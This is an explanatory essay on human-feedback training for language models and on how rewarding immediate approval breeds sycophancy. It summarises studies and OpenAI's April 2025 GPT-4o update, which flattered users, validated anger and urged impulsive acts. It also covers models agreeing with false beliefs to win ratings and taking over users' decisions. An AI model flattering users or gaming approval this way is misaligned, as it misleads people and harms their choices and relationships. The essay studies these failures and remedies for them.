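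OpenAI argues that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but that personalisation should have boundaries, which the public should help to set. Its own exercise shows why ordinary ratings are a poor way to set them. Participants judged replies one at a time, without weighing, for example, how a permissive rule on erotica might affect children. Kirk and colleagues add that people may reach different conclusions in a group discussion than alone.

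A rating also doesn't show whether the rater thinks the reply should be available to others. Someone can dislike a religious reply and still think that a religious user should be able to get one. To find out what limits people would set, a developer has to ask a sample of everyone those limits would affect which replies should be available to anyone who wants them.

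## What goes wrong when immediate approval is the objective?

Each rating records how much someone liked a reply at the time, however the developer combines the ratings. A person who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the advice in seconds, but learns whether it was right only after the television arrives. The developer may care more about accuracy, or about whether the person is better off a month later, and a rating given within minutes measures neither directly.

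Optimizing for immediate approval does little harm when people like the replies that are best for them. It causes problems when a reply can score higher without being more useful, for instance by flattering the reader, because training makes high-scoring replies more probable regardless of why they scored well.

### Traits that training strengthened in PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues looked for this problem in PRISM-X by measuring how training on PRISM's feedback had changed the models, then testing whether participants rewarded the changes. GPT-5.4 scored the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits.

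| Trait | What a high score means | Change with training | Slider points per extra trait point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Concrete, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | Excessive agreement, unearned flattery, avoiding disagreement | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | Acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | Taking clear positions | −0.11 | No significant effect |

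The third column compares the personal and pooled models with the base and prompted ones. The last column comes from a regression that predicts participants' slider scores (out of 100) from all four traits and length together. The personal and pooled models also wrote 297 more characters per conversation, and participants favoured longer replies.

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the gap of about 7 slider points between the two pairs of models. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Participants therefore got more of the concrete, tailored answers they rewarded most, along with some extra flattery, which they rewarded less.

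These figures are associations, because nobody varied the traits at random. A person who is enjoying a conversation may write warmer messages and so receive warmer replies. GPT-5.4 gave very similar scores when it repeated the task, but that doesn't show that people would call the same replies flattering. The study didn't follow participants afterwards to see whether the flattery harmed them.

### HUMAINE's more favourable evidence

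Prolific used a language model to score the conversations behind 49,383 HUMAINE votes for effectiveness (how far each model achieved the person's goal), flattery and verbosity. It then compared the number of "taste wins", in which the more effective model won without being longer or more flattering, with the number of "cheap wins", in which the winner was less effective but longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common, making up about 71% of the two groups combined.

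Most votes probably belong to neither group. Prolific reports that cheap wins rose from 6.6% of contests in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026, while taste wins' lead over cheap wins shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 6. By those figures, taste wins make up roughly one vote in six. Prolific attributes the trend to models becoming more similar in quality, so that flattery or length decides more contests.

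A second analysis used all the votes and reported odds ratios. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so an even contest has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.12 means that a model's odds of winning rise by 12% for each standard deviation by which it exceeds the other model on a trait.

| Trait | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength | Adjusted chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
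|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The adjustment removes the part of the effect that comes from some models being better than others in general. Flattery's odds ratio falls after the adjustment, which suggests that models that flatter tended to win. Prolific says the ratio falls because weak models happen to flatter, but weak models lose more often, so adjusting for their weakness would make flattery look more helpful. Some of the models that flatter may have won partly because they do, in which case the adjustment removes some of the real effect and 1.12 is too low.

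Models that expressed appropriate uncertainty did slightly worse than overconfident ones (odds ratio 0.91). Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got high marks from the AI judge for completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half with participants. HUMAINE has no answer key, so the judge's marks are only another model's assessment and don't establish that the replies were accurate.

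Prolific also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells access to participants and its report concludes that ordinary people have better taste than AI developers assume. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't check the scores. PRISM-X also recruited through Prolific, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the human study.

### Why do the two studies disagree about length?

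PRISM-X's participants strongly favoured longer first replies, while verbosity was a slight disadvantage in HUMAINE. One likely reason is that PRISM-X's first replies were short, averaging about 50 to 60 words, so one more sentence may contain the detail that makes the reply useful. Longer replies are unlikely to have helped the HUMAINE participants who complained of "walls of text".

The studies also measured different things. Kirk and colleagues counted characters, while Prolific used a language model to judge verbosity, which may have penalised padding more than length. Prolific notes that long replies do well when they are more complete. Waiting time may also matter, because HUMAINE's participants watched the text appear and some objected to slow replies.

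Neither study randomised length. A researcher could separate length from content by having one model write a short and a long version of each answer, with the same facts in both, and randomising which version people see. Until someone does this, a length correction estimated from short replies is a poor guide to long ones.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Training can magnify even a slight advantage, such as a 53% chance of winning. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this.

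Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. The exact solution to the penalised training goal is then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(gap / β)

The gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β has the same role as in DPO. If people choose the agreeing reply 53% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.12. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 3.3. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would then agree about 45% of the time. A model that never agreed before training would not start, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

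If people prefer corrections, the gap is negative and the same formula predicts less agreement. To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

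Shapira and colleagues suspect that live conversations make the bias worse. The same participant writes the question and judges the replies, so if they hold a misconception, a reply that repeats it looks correct to them. Someone else judging a stored transcript may not share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, but a collector could by having other people judge the same replies.

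### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

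Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests and gave the update to a small number of users, comparing their clicks, choices and usage with those of other users. Both checks looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like the model. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that releasing the update was a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day.

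OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The case doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of their separate effects. It is better evidence of a flaw in the testing. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check it, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

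### Do people end up worse off?

A developer has little reason to remove flattery that people enjoy unless it harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for one possible harm in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that didn't simply take their side. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies about 9% higher and trusted it more. They also considered themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The study measured intentions, not what people went on to do.

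Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic model found the conversations more helpful than did participants who used a neutral model. But the sycophantic model's users were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). This difference is small, the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory, and both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

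Ratings from ordinary use show a similar conflict. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-up than average.

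Approval was far lower when users had acted on the model's decisions, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, and often regretted it. It stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. People can give a bad outcome a low rating only if they notice it. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the data don't prove that people preferred riskier replies.

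### Removing length and flattery from the scores

A developer can estimate how much flattery and length raise a model's score, then subtract that amount. Prolific did this to HUMAINE's ranking and also removed the benefit of unjustified confidence. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.99. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, but little else changed near the top.

That is reassuring for rankings but not for training. A ranking only compares models, so if they all became more flattering at the same rate, the order would stay the same.

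For training, Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, and λ is the smallest number that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, λ would be 0.12, which cancels the gap and leaves the model agreeing 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of training as little as possible.

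To use Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty, a developer needs a program that can tell when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. That is feasible for trivia, but a quarrel between friends has no reference answer to check against. Earlier work found that penalising agreement reduces sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their version preserves the other benefits of training.

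### Asking after the outcome

The best evidence for delayed feedback comes from a simulated shop in *RLHS* (2025). Liang, Hu and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model to advise customers, using feedback from a language model playing the customer. The simulated customer judged one version's advice immediately and the other's after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

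The researchers then asked 200 people to choose products with help from one of the two versions. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see which products met it. They rated the advice, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the advice again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
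| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A decision scored −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product. The immediate ratings were almost identical and did not reveal that one assistant was misleading people.

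Shopping for one feature is an unusually easy case, because the outcome is clear and the researchers could reveal it minutes later. The effects of advice about health or work take longer to appear, but following up is still practical, at least with paid participants. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and about 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75% said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

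Immediate approval isn't always misleading. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people rated a chatbot session well above a comparison task that day, and a week later they were still more likely to report having gained a sudden insight. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) found that people were more willing to recommend a chatbot than a control condition. The gap shrank from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32 over two weeks but didn't disappear.

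Asking for feedback later doesn't help by itself. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the sycophantic model as more helpful throughout. A later question is most useful when the person has learned something in the meantime, such as whether the product worked or what the doctor said. A developer should ask what happened as well as how satisfied the person is now. The developer also has to apply the answer to the reply that gave the advice, which is difficult if the person has had thirty conversations since.

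### Separate accuracy ratings and written principles

Collectors could instead ask people to rate a reply's accuracy separately from how much they liked it. One result from Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that people can distinguish the two. When 391 people rated a sycophantic or a neutral model, the sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but not significantly higher for practical information. HUMAINE's halo effect is evidence against this, because participants' answers about different qualities mostly rose and fell together.

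Even a careful participant can rate only how accurate a reply seems. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness can't tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. People with sources or expertise therefore need to check the accuracy of at least a sample of the replies.

Written principles can help developers decide what to protect when users would approve of something else, but they work only if somebody enforces them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI still released a sycophantic update that month because no release test checked for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such problems even when user test results are good.

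Anthropic's experience suggests that broad principles are not enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts, which they had designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. This barely changed how common such replies were, so the reward model didn't favour them the way users apparently did, but it didn't discourage them either.

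### Whose judgement should count?

Each of these remedies can lead a developer to train against something people chose. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the model they most wanted to continue with. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They had tried the alternatives, and a person who wants comfort after a bad day isn't mistaken about wanting it. A developer who removes that option replaces what people want with a view about what they *should* want. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's can disempower them, even if the intent is good.

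GPT-4o's users made this objection themselves. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and the #Keep4o protest led the company to temporarily restore it for paying users, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts, in which paying customers described the removal as a violation of their right to choose their own tools. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model. Some see that attachment as a reason to respect people's choice, and others as a sign that a model trained to please had shaped that choice.

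The objection is weak when the model gets facts wrong. A false assurance does not help the shopper who asked for 8K resolution, and the researchers judged the advice by the shopper's own requirement. The objection is much stronger when it concerns tone or how often a model should challenge someone. In those cases, a developer can let users choose the style of the replies while keeping the replies equally accurate.

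Personal conflicts are harder because someone may know that a model is taking their side, prefer it that way, and still be glad of it a month later. Asking them to rate the advice again would then only confirm the first rating, and the other person in the conflict never rates it.
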